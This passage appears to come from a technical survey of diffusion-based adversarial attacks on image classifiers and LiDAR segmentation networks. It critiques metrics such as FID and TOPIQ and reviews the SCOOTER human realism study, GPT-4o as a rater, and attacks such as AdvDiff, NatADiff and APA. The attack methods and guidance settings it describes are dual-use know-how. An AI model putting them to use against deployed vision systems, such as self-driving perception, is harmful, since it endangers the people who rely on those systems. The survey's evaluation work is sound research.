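TOPIQ uses the same attention formula as Stable Diffusion to correct this. Features from a network's deeper layers, which respond to objects, act as queries that select which fine distortions count. A final stage turns the selected features into a quality score, where higher is better. The full-reference version also uses the differences between the image's features and the original's. The no-reference version needs no original, so it could score an image made from noise. However, it learns from people's ratings of image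 quality, and a sharp, noise-free image can still be obviously artificial.

Chen, Mo and colleagues weighted the LPIPS differences at each location by how strongly the original image activated the network there. The weighted score matched people's ratings of a standard set of distorted images better than unweighted LPIPS did, and it required no further training.

### Describing a whole set of images

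The Inception Score comes from Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. They run the Inception classifier on every generated image and compute

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's distribution over labels for one image, $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over the set, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Salimans and colleagues advise using about 50,000 images because the score partly measures variety. For a single image, $p(y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ are the same, so the score is exactly 1 whatever the image looks like.

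The Inception Score is a poor measure for adversarial images because confident labels raise it even when they are wrong. Many attacks produce confident wrong labels.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID because the Inception Score takes no account of real photographs. FID takes 2,048 features per image from the Inception network, fits a Gaussian to the features of each set and measures the distance between the two Gaussians:

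$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\nu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(A) + \mathrm{Tr}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)$$

The photographs' features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $A$, and those of the images under test have mean $\nu$ and covariance $B$. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\mathrm{Tr}(A)$ is the total variance of the photographs' features. FID rose steadily as Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirling to photographs of faces.

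FID can't certify a single image, because one image has no spread. If $B$ is set to zero and the image's features are $f$, the formula reduces to

$$\|\mu - f\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(A)$$

The average of $\|\mu - f\|^2$ over the photographs is $\mathrm{Tr}(A)$, so a real photograph scores $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A)$ on average. An image whose features exactly matched the mean would score half that, even though it would be unlike any ordinary photograph. In a large set, one grotesque image barely changes the mean or the covariance, so the set can have a low FID even if it contains some images that nobody would mistake for photographs.

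FID can also reflect how close images are to their originals. If a paper compares altered photographs with their own originals, the subjects match exactly, which helps keep FID low. Newly generated images have no originals to match, so their FID isn't comparable with that of an attack on photographs.

Small image sets also make the usual estimate of the Fréchet Inception Distance inaccurate. The estimate uses the covariance of 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million separate entries. With 1,000 images, a typical number in tests of these attacks, more than half of the directions in feature space have no measured spread. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian data with $d$ features and $n$ images, the usual estimate can be wrong by an amount that grows as $d^2/n$, even when averaged over many repeated samples.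 Random variation between samples is a smaller problem. In some of the paper's tests on image generators, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

Using the same number of images for every attack doesn't solve this. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias depends on the generator, so one model can score better than another only because its bias is smaller. They estimate the score for an infinite set by extrapolation. In the simplest version that Chen, Li and colleagues describe, one splits $N$ images into a third and two thirds, computes FID for each part, doubles the result for the larger part and subtracts the result for the smaller. The main part of the bias is proportional to $1/n$, so it cancels:

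$$2\cdot\frac{3}{2N} - \frac{3}{N} = 0$$

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) offers another solution, the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the same features without fitting Gaussians and has no such bias.

### SCOOTER: asking people which images look altered

The largest test of what people notice is *SCOOTER*, in which 346 participants rated images from six attacks. In *How Real Is Real?* (2024), the same team, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, had planned to use 690 people per attack, but simulations with the first results indicated that 50 were enough. The final study used 74, 61 and 61 people for three attacks that change colours, and 50 each for DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP.

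All six attacks targeted the same ResNet-50, which had been trained on attacked images to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. The researchers chose 2,966 photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. Each photograph contained exactly one object from the label list, so that a second valid label would not be counted as a successful attack. The researchers also removed or cropped photographs with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing, so that participants would not correctly call an original photograph "modified".

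Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and identify the edited image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 106 images, one at a time: 50 original photographs, 50 images that had fooled the network and six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real", with 0 for "unsure". Nobody saw an altered image beside its original, so the ratings measure realism, not closeness to the original. Participants also never said what an image showed, so the ratings don't measure label preservation.

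| Attack | Success against the network | Altered images | Original photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

DiffAttack and ACA change a photograph's latent, and AdvPP samples variations of the photograph. SemanticAdv, the oldest of the three colour attacks, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. cAdv recolours separate regions with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool recolours them with colours common for that kind of region in real scenes.

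SemanticAdv's images looked more realistic than DiffAttack's and about as realistic as ACA's, although the researchers had expected newer and more complex attacks to do better. Natural Color Fool, which was meant to choose plausible colours, produced the least realistic images. It often covered the image with strong, unnatural colour, while cAdv left distinctive patches and SemanticAdv tended to add a subtler grey cast.

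The diffusion attacks changed images in different ways. DiffAttack mostly changed edges in the background, which made some textures too smooth, and it visibly damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed things in the background. ACA produced essentially new images, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. Some of ACA's images may no longer have matched their original labels, but the ratings don't measure this because the study didn't ask people to name the main object.

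The original photographs received lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA studies than in the DiffAttack study, although they came from the same collection. Participants also took longer, about 8.3 seconds per image compared with 6.6 for DiffAttack. Subtler alterations apparently made people suspicious of the originals too. Because a rating depends partly on what else the person has seen, the gap between ratings of original and altered images is a fairer comparison than the altered-image rating alone.

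### Testing whether two averages are equivalent

An ordinary significance test can't show that altered images look as real as the originals. It only measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one.

*SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. The researchers first set a margin of 0.2 rating points, within which they treat two averages as practically equal. Let $\Delta$ be the true average rating of original photographs minus that of altered images. The procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), tries to reject two statements separately:

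$$\Delta < -0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta > 0.2$$

An attack passes only if one-sided tests at the 5% level reject both the hypothesis that the true gap is at most −0.2 and the hypothesis that it is at least 0.2. In a large sample, this requires both $(\hat\Delta + 0.2)/\mathrm{SE}$ and $(0.2 - \hat\Delta)/\mathrm{SE}$ to exceed about 1.65, where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated gap and $\mathrm{SE}$ is its standard error.

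Suppose the estimated gap is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.05, the two values are 5 and 3, and the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, they are 1.67 and 1, and the attack fails because the true gap might still be larger than 0.2. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, so the attack would wrongly seem to pass even in the small, noisy study.

Each participant rated a different random selection of images, and some people are more suspicious than others. The researchers estimated the gap with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for these differences, and then applied the test.

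None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The data easily rejected the hypothesis that altered images looked more real than the originals by more than the 0.2 margin. They didn't reject the hypothesis that altered images looked less real by more than that margin, and the p-value was 1.000 for every attack. Failing an equivalence test doesn't normally prove a difference, since a small study can fail too. But a p-value this close to 1 means that a test in the opposite direction would give very strong evidence of a gap above 0.2.

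The margin is somewhat arbitrary because it reflects the normal variation between groups of raters, not the difference that would matter to an attacker or a defender. To set it, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies and looked at how much the average rating of the original photographs varied. In the study with the widest range, the average ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or about 0.18 either side of the middle. All six attacks would have failed the test even with a margin of one full point.

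The test also compares average ratings, but an attacker may need only one convincing image. Across all six studies, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 for altered images and 1.3 for original photographs. Because the gap in average ratings was only 1.11, many of AdvPP's images were probably rated as high as ordinary photographs.

### Do successful attacks look less real?

The researchers conclude that an attack's success against a model doesn't correlate with how well it fools people. But in their own figures for the three diffusion attacks, those that succeeded more often fooled people less well. DiffAttack succeeded most often and had the largest gap, ACA was second on both measures, and AdvPP was third. This suggests a correlation, but three attacks would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the figures can't settle the question.

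Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between the success rate and the rating gap is about 0.71, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. A correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur about 14% of the time if the two were unrelated. Six attacks are too few to establish a relationship or to rule one out.

A seventh attack fits the same pattern. It works without the victim's gradients, using a group of surrogate models and stopping at the smallest change that fools a separate group. It fooled the network with 108 of the 2,966 photographs, or 3.6%. Fifty more participants rated those images −0.52 on average and the originals 0.49. This gap of 1.01 was the smallest for any of the attacks, but the attack still failed the equivalence test. Including it raises the rank correlation to 0.82, but this mixes a transfer rate with success rates from attacks that had the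 victim's gradients.

The way the study chose its images may explain part of the pattern. Participants rated only altered images that had fooled the network. AdvPP fooled it on 8% of the photographs, while Natural Color Fool did so on nearly all of them. If AdvPP had made stronger changes to succeed more often, the additional images might well have looked worse. The ratings therefore don't show how AdvPP and DiffAttack would compare at the same success rate.

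The researchers also ran every altered image through four ordinary classifiers and, within each attack, compared the number of classifiers an image fooled with its average human rating. The rank correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. They were negative for all three diffusion attacks, meaning that images that fooled more classifiers tended to look slightly less real, but only the correlations for DiffAttack and ACA were clearly distinguishable from zero.

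### Automatic scores against people's ratings

*SCOOTER* scored the same attacks with eight automatic measures and combined the rankings. Natural Color Fool, which people had found the least realistic, came first with 31 points. SemanticAdv and DiffAttack had 21 each, cAdv 19, AdvPP 17 and ACA 11. The researchers describe this order as almost the direct opposite of the human ranking.

One of the eight measures was a Fréchet distance, calculated like FID but with features from a newer network, DINOv2. It reversed the order of people's altered-image ratings exactly:

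| Attack | Altered-image rating | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Number of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | about 241 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | about 421 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | about 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | about 1,341 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | about 914 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 147 | about 2,735 |

The last column, calculated from the success rates, suggests that the high distances come from small image sets rather than a disagreement about realism. Small sets inflate a Fréchet distance, and the attacks with the fewest images have the highest distances. The rank correlation between more images and a lower distance is 0.83. AdvPP's images also covered only a small part of the subjects in the 2,966 photographs used for comparison, so they would have scored badly even if they had all been unaltered originals. A fair comparison would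 use equal numbers of images showing the same subjects.

A kernel distance, which doesn't have this bias, agreed with people better. It ranked SemanticAdv first and AdvPP second, and people chose the same top two in the opposite order. But it still ranked the two attacks with the most conspicuous colours above ACA and DiffAttack, perhaps because the DINOv2 features respond more to shapes and textures than to unusual colours. So part of the disagreement with people seems to be real, though the unequal sets may explain much of the direct reversal.

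The researchers also tested 15 full-reference measures on individual images, where the size of the set doesn't matter. They correlated each measure with the image's average human rating. TOPIQ was the most consistent, but its rank correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one attack:

| Attack | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 measures |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.46 | 0.46 (TOPIQ) |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 | 0.27 (TOPIQ) |
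| ACA | 0.14 | 0.14 (TOPIQ) |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.13 | 0.15 (PSNR) |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 0.10 (TOPIQ) |
| cAdv | −0.06 | 0.17 (PieAPP, another trained measure) |

SSIM had the lowest correlation of all for SemanticAdv, at 0.07. A likely reason is that SemanticAdv changes hue and saturation but leaves each pixel's maximum colour value unchanged, while SSIM mainly compares patterns of intensity.

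These low correlations may be partly due to noisy human ratings rather than only to bad measures, since most images had very few ratings. Each rated DiffAttack image had about two on average, and each Natural Color Fool image had fewer than two. No measure could correlate strongly with averages that unreliable. SemanticAdv, with about nine ratings per image, also had the highest correlation. But AdvPP had about ten ratings per image, and TOPIQ's correlation there was still only 0.10, so noise can't fully explain the low correlations.

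The other cause is that full-reference measures compare an altered image with its original, while the participants judged realism without seeing the original. ACA may turn a photograph into a quite different but plausible one, which should score badly for closeness and well for realism, so a low correlation between the two is expected. Papers therefore can't use LPIPS or SSIM as evidence that an image looks unaltered, though the scores can still be valid measures of closeness.

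### GPT-4o as a rater

A full set of human ratings for one attack cost about £215, so in 2025 the researchers tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheaper substitute. They turned the participants' instructions into a prompt and asked the model to rate each image separately on the same scale. Rating nearly 3,000 images would cost about $4.90.

| Images | People's average | GPT-4o's average | Share that GPT-4o rated on the correct side of zero |
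|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.59 to 1.03 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |

GPT-4o rated the original photographs much more confidently than people did, and it recognised most altered images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack. But it gave AdvPP's images a positive average rating and missed more than a third of ACA's. It was therefore least reliable for two of the attacks with the smallest gaps in the human study, where a researcher would most need an accurate answer.

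GPT-4o's ranking of the attacks was still far closer to people's ranking than the Fréchet distance's was, with a rank correlation of 0.77 with the altered-image ratings. The researchers recommend GPT-4o only as a first check. A low average from it is good reason to expect that people will notice the changes, but a high average isn't evidence that they won't. The results apply to one model and one prompt, and newer models could do better or worse.

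### Suspicious viewers and a hardened victim

The participants in *SCOOTER* were looking for alterations. *SCOOTER* advertised for them by asking how good they were at detecting modified images, and its instructions included examples of noise, odd colours and unnaturally sharp edges. They set their screens to full brightness and could compete for a place on a leaderboard. Excluding attention checks, half of the images they rated were altered. Someone scrolling past a picture online, or checking thousands of uploads when very few are altered, would probably notice much less.

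Earlier research suggests that such conditions affect ratings. Wang, Bovik and colleagues note that people rate the quality of the same image differently when given different instructions. Salimans and colleagues found that annotators judged generated images much more harshly after feedback on their own mistakes, because they learned which flaws to look for. The ratings are therefore best read as a demanding test of realism, and they don't measure what share of altered images would go unnoticed in ordinary use.

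The participants were also younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. The researchers found some differences between age groups, but no group rated the altered images as highly as the originals.

The choice of victim network may also have made the attacks look worse. The network was trained to resist small pixel changes, which forces an attack to make larger or more visible ones. The researchers also chose photographs that the network classified with high confidence, which made it harder to fool. DiffAttack fooled it with 45.2% of the photographs, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in tests by Zhao and colleagues. In the small survey by Shaar and colleagues, which also used an ordinary ResNet-50, people judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be unmodified. This is hard to reconcile with an average rating of −1.39, although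 the two surveys also differed in their questions and participants.

The researchers argue that a hardened network is the more realistic target, since a careful operator would use one. They decided against repeating the study with a different target because they estimated that new ratings of all six attacks would cost about $1,750 and that ACA alone would need about 124 hours of GPU time. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the gap comes from the attacks and how much from the network they had to fool.

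## How attack success changes with realism

*SCOOTER*'s ratings don't establish whether more successful attacks look less real, partly because it ran each attack at only one strength. Researchers can instead vary the strength of a single attack and record its success and image quality at each setting. They can also check whether one attack succeeds more often than another at the same image quality. An attack whose images look worse as its strength increases may still beat an older attack on both success and quality. Nearly all the quality figures in these tests are automatic scores, not people's ratings.

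### Turning up a single attack

Chen and colleagues plotted AdvDiffuser's success rates, from roughly 40% to 100%, against FID, LPIPS and SSIM for attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist them. They compared it with two versions of the attack that won the 2021 competition. AdvDiffuser scored better than both on all three measures throughout that range. Its largest change to any single pixel was bigger than that of the other attacks, but the researchers hadn't tried to limit it.

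Image quality also gets somewhat worse when the target network is harder to fool. AdvDiffuser's FID rose from 20.9 against an undefended network to between 25.9 and 27.2 against three hardened ones, and its LPIPS rose from 0.03 to 0.05. AdvDiffuser stops taking gradient steps once the network misclassifies the image, so it probably takes more steps against hardened networks.

Dai and colleagues varied AdvDiff's two guidance scales, the number of repeated runs and the point where guidance starts. More runs raised success but lowered image quality. They say success doesn't change much within a suitable range of scales. They also note that an attacker who accepts slower generation can use weaker guidance to get better images, so computing time is also part of the trade-off.

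Dai and colleagues measured image quality in these tests with the Inception Score. They acknowledge that an attack that transfers to the Inception classifier changes this score directly, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the images look worse.

The full version of NatADiff's guidance sweep, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, gives the clearest numbers. Collins and colleagues used only 50 pictures at each scale, which inflates FID throughout, but the differences between scales are still informative because the sets are the same size.

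| Guidance scale | Success against ResNet-50 | Average success against eight others | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33.0% | 233.5 |
| 50 | 62% | 39.8% | 242.4 |
| 100 | 86% | 47.3% | 266.5 |
| 200 | 96% | 63.3% | 319.0 |

Raising guidance from 20 to 50 increased FID by about 0.4 for each extra percentage point of success against ResNet-50. The increase was 1.0 per point from 50 to 100, and 5.3 from 100 to 200. The last figure is imprecise because there were so few pictures, but the pattern fits the one-step formula for guidance, in which the loss of realism grows faster than the gain in attack success.

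Transfer kept rising after success against the surrogate had almost levelled off, perhaps partly because the pictures were deteriorating. With ViT-H as the surrogate, doubling the scale from 100 to 200 raised average success against the other eight classifiers from 45% to 77%, close to the 86% against ViT-H itself. The Inception Score, which had barely moved at lower scales, fell from 3.9 to 2.9. Collins and colleagues think excessive guidance had pushed these pictures away from what the diffusion model normally produces. Any classifier may misread a badly distorted picture, even if the attack hasn't found a weakness that classifiers share.

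Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. NatADiff's main test fooled ResNet-50 with 96.9% of 2,000 pictures, compared with 62% in the table. It started from a scale of 50 and retried failures up to four times, raising the scale by 15 each time. The published settings list the same retries for the sweep, but the gap suggests that the sweep counted only first attempts. If each attempt independently had a 62% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed $1 - 0.38^5 \approx 99\%$ of the time. Retrying is a sensible way to protect realism, because only pictures that fail at a lower scale are retried at a higher one. But it makes a success rate hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of attempts.

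### More guidance in LiDAR scans

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, July 2026) measured the effect of guidance on a different kind of image, the LiDAR range image. LiDAR sensors, which many self-driving cars use, measure distances with laser pulses. Each pixel in a range image stands for a direction and stores the distance to whatever lies there. The attacks targeted segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, building and so on.

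Their diffusion model generates a scan from a map of the intended labels. In the second half of a 50-step run, the attack moves the latent after each denoising step:

$$z_{t-1} \leftarrow z_{t-1} + s\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate's error over all the labelled pixels, and every push has the same size, $s$.

A network's mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the area where its prediction and the label map both assign a class, divided by the area where either does, averaged over the classes. Bouras and colleagues report how far mIoU falls relative to its value on scans generated without the attack. They measure realism with the Fréchet Range Image Distance (FRID), a version of FID that uses features from a LiDAR network. The table gives results for 1,024 scans per setting, with CENet as the surrogate network.

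| Guidance scale $s$ | Share of the run before guidance starts | Fall in CENet's mIoU | Fall in RangeNet++'s mIoU | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 106.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| 6 | 50% | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| 6 | 25% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 123.2 |
| 10 | 75% | 50.5% | 36.0% | 117.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |

With the usual start at 50%, the scans moved clearly away from real data only at $s = 10$. The weakest attack had a better FRID than no attack. Bouras and colleagues treat that difference as statistical noise, so the small rise at $s = 6$ may be noise too.

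Starting the pushes earlier increased both the damage and the FRID, and improved transfer. At $s = 6$, the earlier start raised RangeNet++'s drop from 86% to 96% of CENet's drop. At $s = 10$, a later start lowered it from 91% to 71%. This is probably because early pushes change the layout of the scene, which both networks rely on, while late pushes change details that matter more to one network than the other.

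SegPGD, a norm-bounded attack that adapts PGD to segmentation, beat guidance at $s = 10$ on all three measures. It altered finished scans within a limit of 0.016, cutting CENet's mIoU by 91.6% and RangeNet++'s by 60.0%, with an FRID of 107.8. Bouras and colleagues emphasise a comparison at a lower limit of 0.004, where SegPGD's FRID was close to that of guidance at $s = 6$ but its transfer was only about half as strong. Guidance loses this advantage once SegPGD's limit is slightly higher.

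FRID may not capture the main benefit of guidance, though. SegPGD with a limit of 0.120 and guidance at $s = 10$ had nearly equal FRIDs, at 133.4 and 136.1, although SegPGD covered the scan with fine noise and guidance left smooth surfaces. FRID also depends on which network extracts the features. When Bouras and colleagues swapped the roles of the two networks, an attack raised FRID by 38%, from 1.43 to 1.97. With the original arrangement, an attack of about the same strength raised it by less than 2%.

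Both networks also did badly on unattacked generated scans, with an mIoU of only 9.2% for CENet and 18.9% for RangeNet++. CENet did better on common classes such as cars, where its score fell from 42.1% before the attack to 5.8% at $s = 6$. However, the test treats the original label map as correct even though guidance changes the shapes in the scan. If a car has moved or lost its shape, a network that labels the new scan correctly still loses points. The measured fall therefore combines real errors with any mismatch between the new scan and the original labels.

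### Towards a wrong label or away from the right one

The standard version of AdvDiff pushes the picture towards a chosen wrong label. Dai and colleagues also tested an untargeted version, which pushes it away from the correct label towards any wrong one. The table compares both with other attacks. The transfer column gives the success rate against ResNet-152 when ResNet-50 is the surrogate. Pictures from the same diffusion model without an attack had an FID of 12.3.

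| Attack | ResNet-50 | Transfer | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, limit 8/255 | 95.1% | 32.5% | 26.5 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Song's attack with a newer GAN | 96.8% | 30.8% | 25.4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 18.3% | 26.8 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 21.1% | 20.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 20.5% | 16.2 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 52.0% | 22.8 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

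The targeted and untargeted versions of AdvDiff fool ResNet-50 about equally often, but the untargeted version transfers two and a half times as well and has a higher FID, which indicates less realistic images. Dai and colleagues explain that moving away from a label doesn't follow the normal diffusion process, which lowers image quality. They suggest that other attacks transfer well because classifiers share much of the gradient that leads away from the correct label.

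The gradients suggest an additional explanation. If a classifier computes a score $h_k$ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$ in the usual way, then

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla h_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla h_j$$

As the chosen wrong label's probability approaches 1, the two terms cancel and the targeted push fades. The untargeted push uses the negative of this gradient for the correct label $y$. As $p_y$ approaches 0, that becomes the average score gradient of the wrong labels minus $\nabla h_y$, which generally isn't zero. The untargeted version therefore keeps pushing after the victim is wrong, while the targeted version largely stops. Some of the difference between them may come from the total amount of pushing. Testing this would require raising the targeted version's scale until its FID reached 22.8 and then comparing transfer.

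The increase in FID may also overstate the visible damage. FID, like LPIPS, is calculated from a classifier's features, which an attack can change without visibly changing the picture. The untargeted pictures fooled Inception-v3 42.7% of the time, and the targeted ones 14.9%. Of two quality scores that need no reference picture, BRISQUE was better for the untargeted pictures and TReS was better for the targeted ones.

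Even so, the untargeted version of AdvDiff did much better than AdvDiffuser on both FID and transfer in this test, so a better method can apparently improve both. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Dai and colleagues wrote their own implementation of AdvDiffuser. Its LPIPS was 0.21 in their test, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in the original AdvDiffuser paper. If they ran it on a latent diffusion model, compression may explain part of the gap, since encoding and decoding alone gave an LPIPS of 0.118 in Shaar and colleagues' test. AdvDiffuser keeps images about as close to their references as AdvDiff does, according to the original paper's figures.

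The scores for AutoAttack, a standard set of norm-bounded attacks, are even harder to believe. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel change, PSNR can't fall below about 30. Shaar and colleagues' encoded photographs had a worse PSNR, 26.0, but their SSIM was 0.843, while AutoAttack's was 0.21. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack's pictures weren't compared with their own originals. If so, the LPIPS and SSIM scores don't show that norm-bounded attacks damage pictures more than diffusion attacks do.

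### Different attacks in the same test

Collins and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running NatADiff and several earlier attacks against the same nine classifiers. Their published averages include the surrogate, and the table also gives averages without it. "Random" and "similar" describe how NatADiff and AdvDiff chose which wrong label to target.

| Surrogate | Attack | Published average | Average without the surrogate | FID |
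|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Unaltered photographs | 5.7% | – | 58.0 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffAttack | 47.2% | 41.6% | 64.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ACA | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.0 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvDiff, similar | 45.7% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | NatADiff, random | 56.8% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50 | NatADiff, similar | 68.2% | 64.3% | 51.4 |
| ViT-H | ACA | 53.2% | 50.3% | 64.2 |
| ViT-H | NatADiff, random | 73.2% | 70.0% | 88.0 |
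| ViT-H | NatADiff, similar | 69.7% | 66.0% | 53.9 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and similar labels, NatADiff appears to beat ACA easily on both attack success and FID, but this comparison has several problems.

Including the surrogate in the average favors attacks that fool it almost every time. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NatADiff with random labels leads ACA by 55.2% to 52.2% in the published averages, but trails it by 49.8% to 50.3% when Inception-v3 is left out.

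The FID figures are also misleading, since several sets of generated pictures have a better FID than the unaltered photographs. A likely cause is FID's bias against small sets. NatADiff's sets contain 2,000 pictures, while the standard photograph collection that ACA and DiffAttack start from contains only 1,000. ACA's FID is only 7.0 higher than that of its starting photographs. Calculating the same difference for NatADiff would require a set of Stable Diffusion pictures made without an attack. Other scores are also inconclusive, since NatADiff does better than ACA on BRISQUE and another no-reference score, NIQE, but worse on TReS. NatADiff's pictures even have better BRISQUE scores than the photographs.

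Errors that would have happened without an attack matter more. Suppose classifiers would misread a share $b$ of the pictures anyway, and the attack causes errors in a share $a$ of the rest. The measured success rate $r$ is then

$$r = b + (1-b)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

For attacks on these photographs, $b$ is about 5.7%, but it is probably much higher for generated pictures, as NatADiff's results with weak guidance suggested. AdvDiff's results with random labels also suggest this. The other classifiers' average error was similar with two very different surrogates, 31.4% with ResNet-50 and 34.2% with ViT-H.

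If $b$ is 30% for NatADiff, its 64.3% corresponds to $a \approx 49\%$, compared with about 47% for ACA, so NatADiff's lead shrinks from fifteen percentage points to two. If $b$ is 20%, the lead is about nine points. This correction is rough, but it shows how much the lead depends on the background errors.

Comparing NatADiff with AdvDiff avoids most of these problems, because Collins and colleagues ran both on Stable Diffusion and chose similar labels by the same rule. Both fooled ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time. Their FIDs were almost equal, but NatADiff's average transfer success rate was 64.3% and AdvDiff's was 38.9%. Label flipping can't account for the 25-point gap, because NatADiff's flip rate was at most 9% in the user study.

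A smaller test on photographs of cat and dog breeds gave a similar result. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and similar labels, NatADiff fooled the two other classifiers 36.5% of the time on average, against 18.2% for AdvDiff. AdvDiff had slightly better BRISQUE and TReS scores. Together, these results are good evidence that better steering can greatly increase transfer without a similar loss of measured quality. However, NatADiff takes over seven times as long per picture.

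Choosing an easier target can also improve both realism and attack success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, similar labels improved NatADiff's transfer and lowered its FID by 15. With ViT-H, random labels had a published average success rate 3.5 points higher than similar labels, but their FID was 88.0, compared with 53.9 for similar labels. Artefacts in the random-label images inflated their success rate, so that run isn't the stronger attack in any useful sense.

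### APA: separating the two aims

Most attacks on photographs optimise a weighted sum of attack success and closeness to the original image. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* introduces Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), which trains for the two goals one after the other. Because the goals conflict, optimising them together can produce a high score at the expense of closeness, which the researchers call reward hacking.

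The first stage teaches the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, $\Delta\theta$. The training maximises

$$R_s(\Delta\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

where $c$ is the prompt. This is the ordinary noise-prediction training, applied to a single picture. Without it, a small change to the inverted latent can produce a visibly different picture. With it, the model tends to return to the photograph even when the latent is disturbed.

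In the second stage, APA carries out the attack by inverting the photograph and updating the latent ten times in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. Each update moves every latent value by at most 0.04, so the total change can't exceed 0.4. This stage has no similarity term, so it relies on the added weights and the limit on the change to keep the picture close to the photograph.

Two additions improve transfer. One also pushes the picture during the denoising steps, as AdvDiff does. To give the surrogate a clean enough input, it blends the photograph's latent $z_0$ with the current clean estimate $\hat z_0$:

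$$z_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,\hat z_0$$

In the early steps, when the estimate is poor, the photograph has the most influence. The other addition, diffusion augmentation, averages clean estimates from different steps with the final picture. It then randomly pads, resizes and brightens the results before the surrogate classifies them. Like NatADiff's transformations, this makes the change less specific to the surrogate.

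The table gives results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One version of APA uses ACA's approximate gradient, and another uses checkpointing to compute the exact gradient. A third changes the embedded prompt instead of the latent.

| Attack | Average success against nine others | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| APA, approximate gradient | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| APA, exact gradient | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
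| APA, prompt | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

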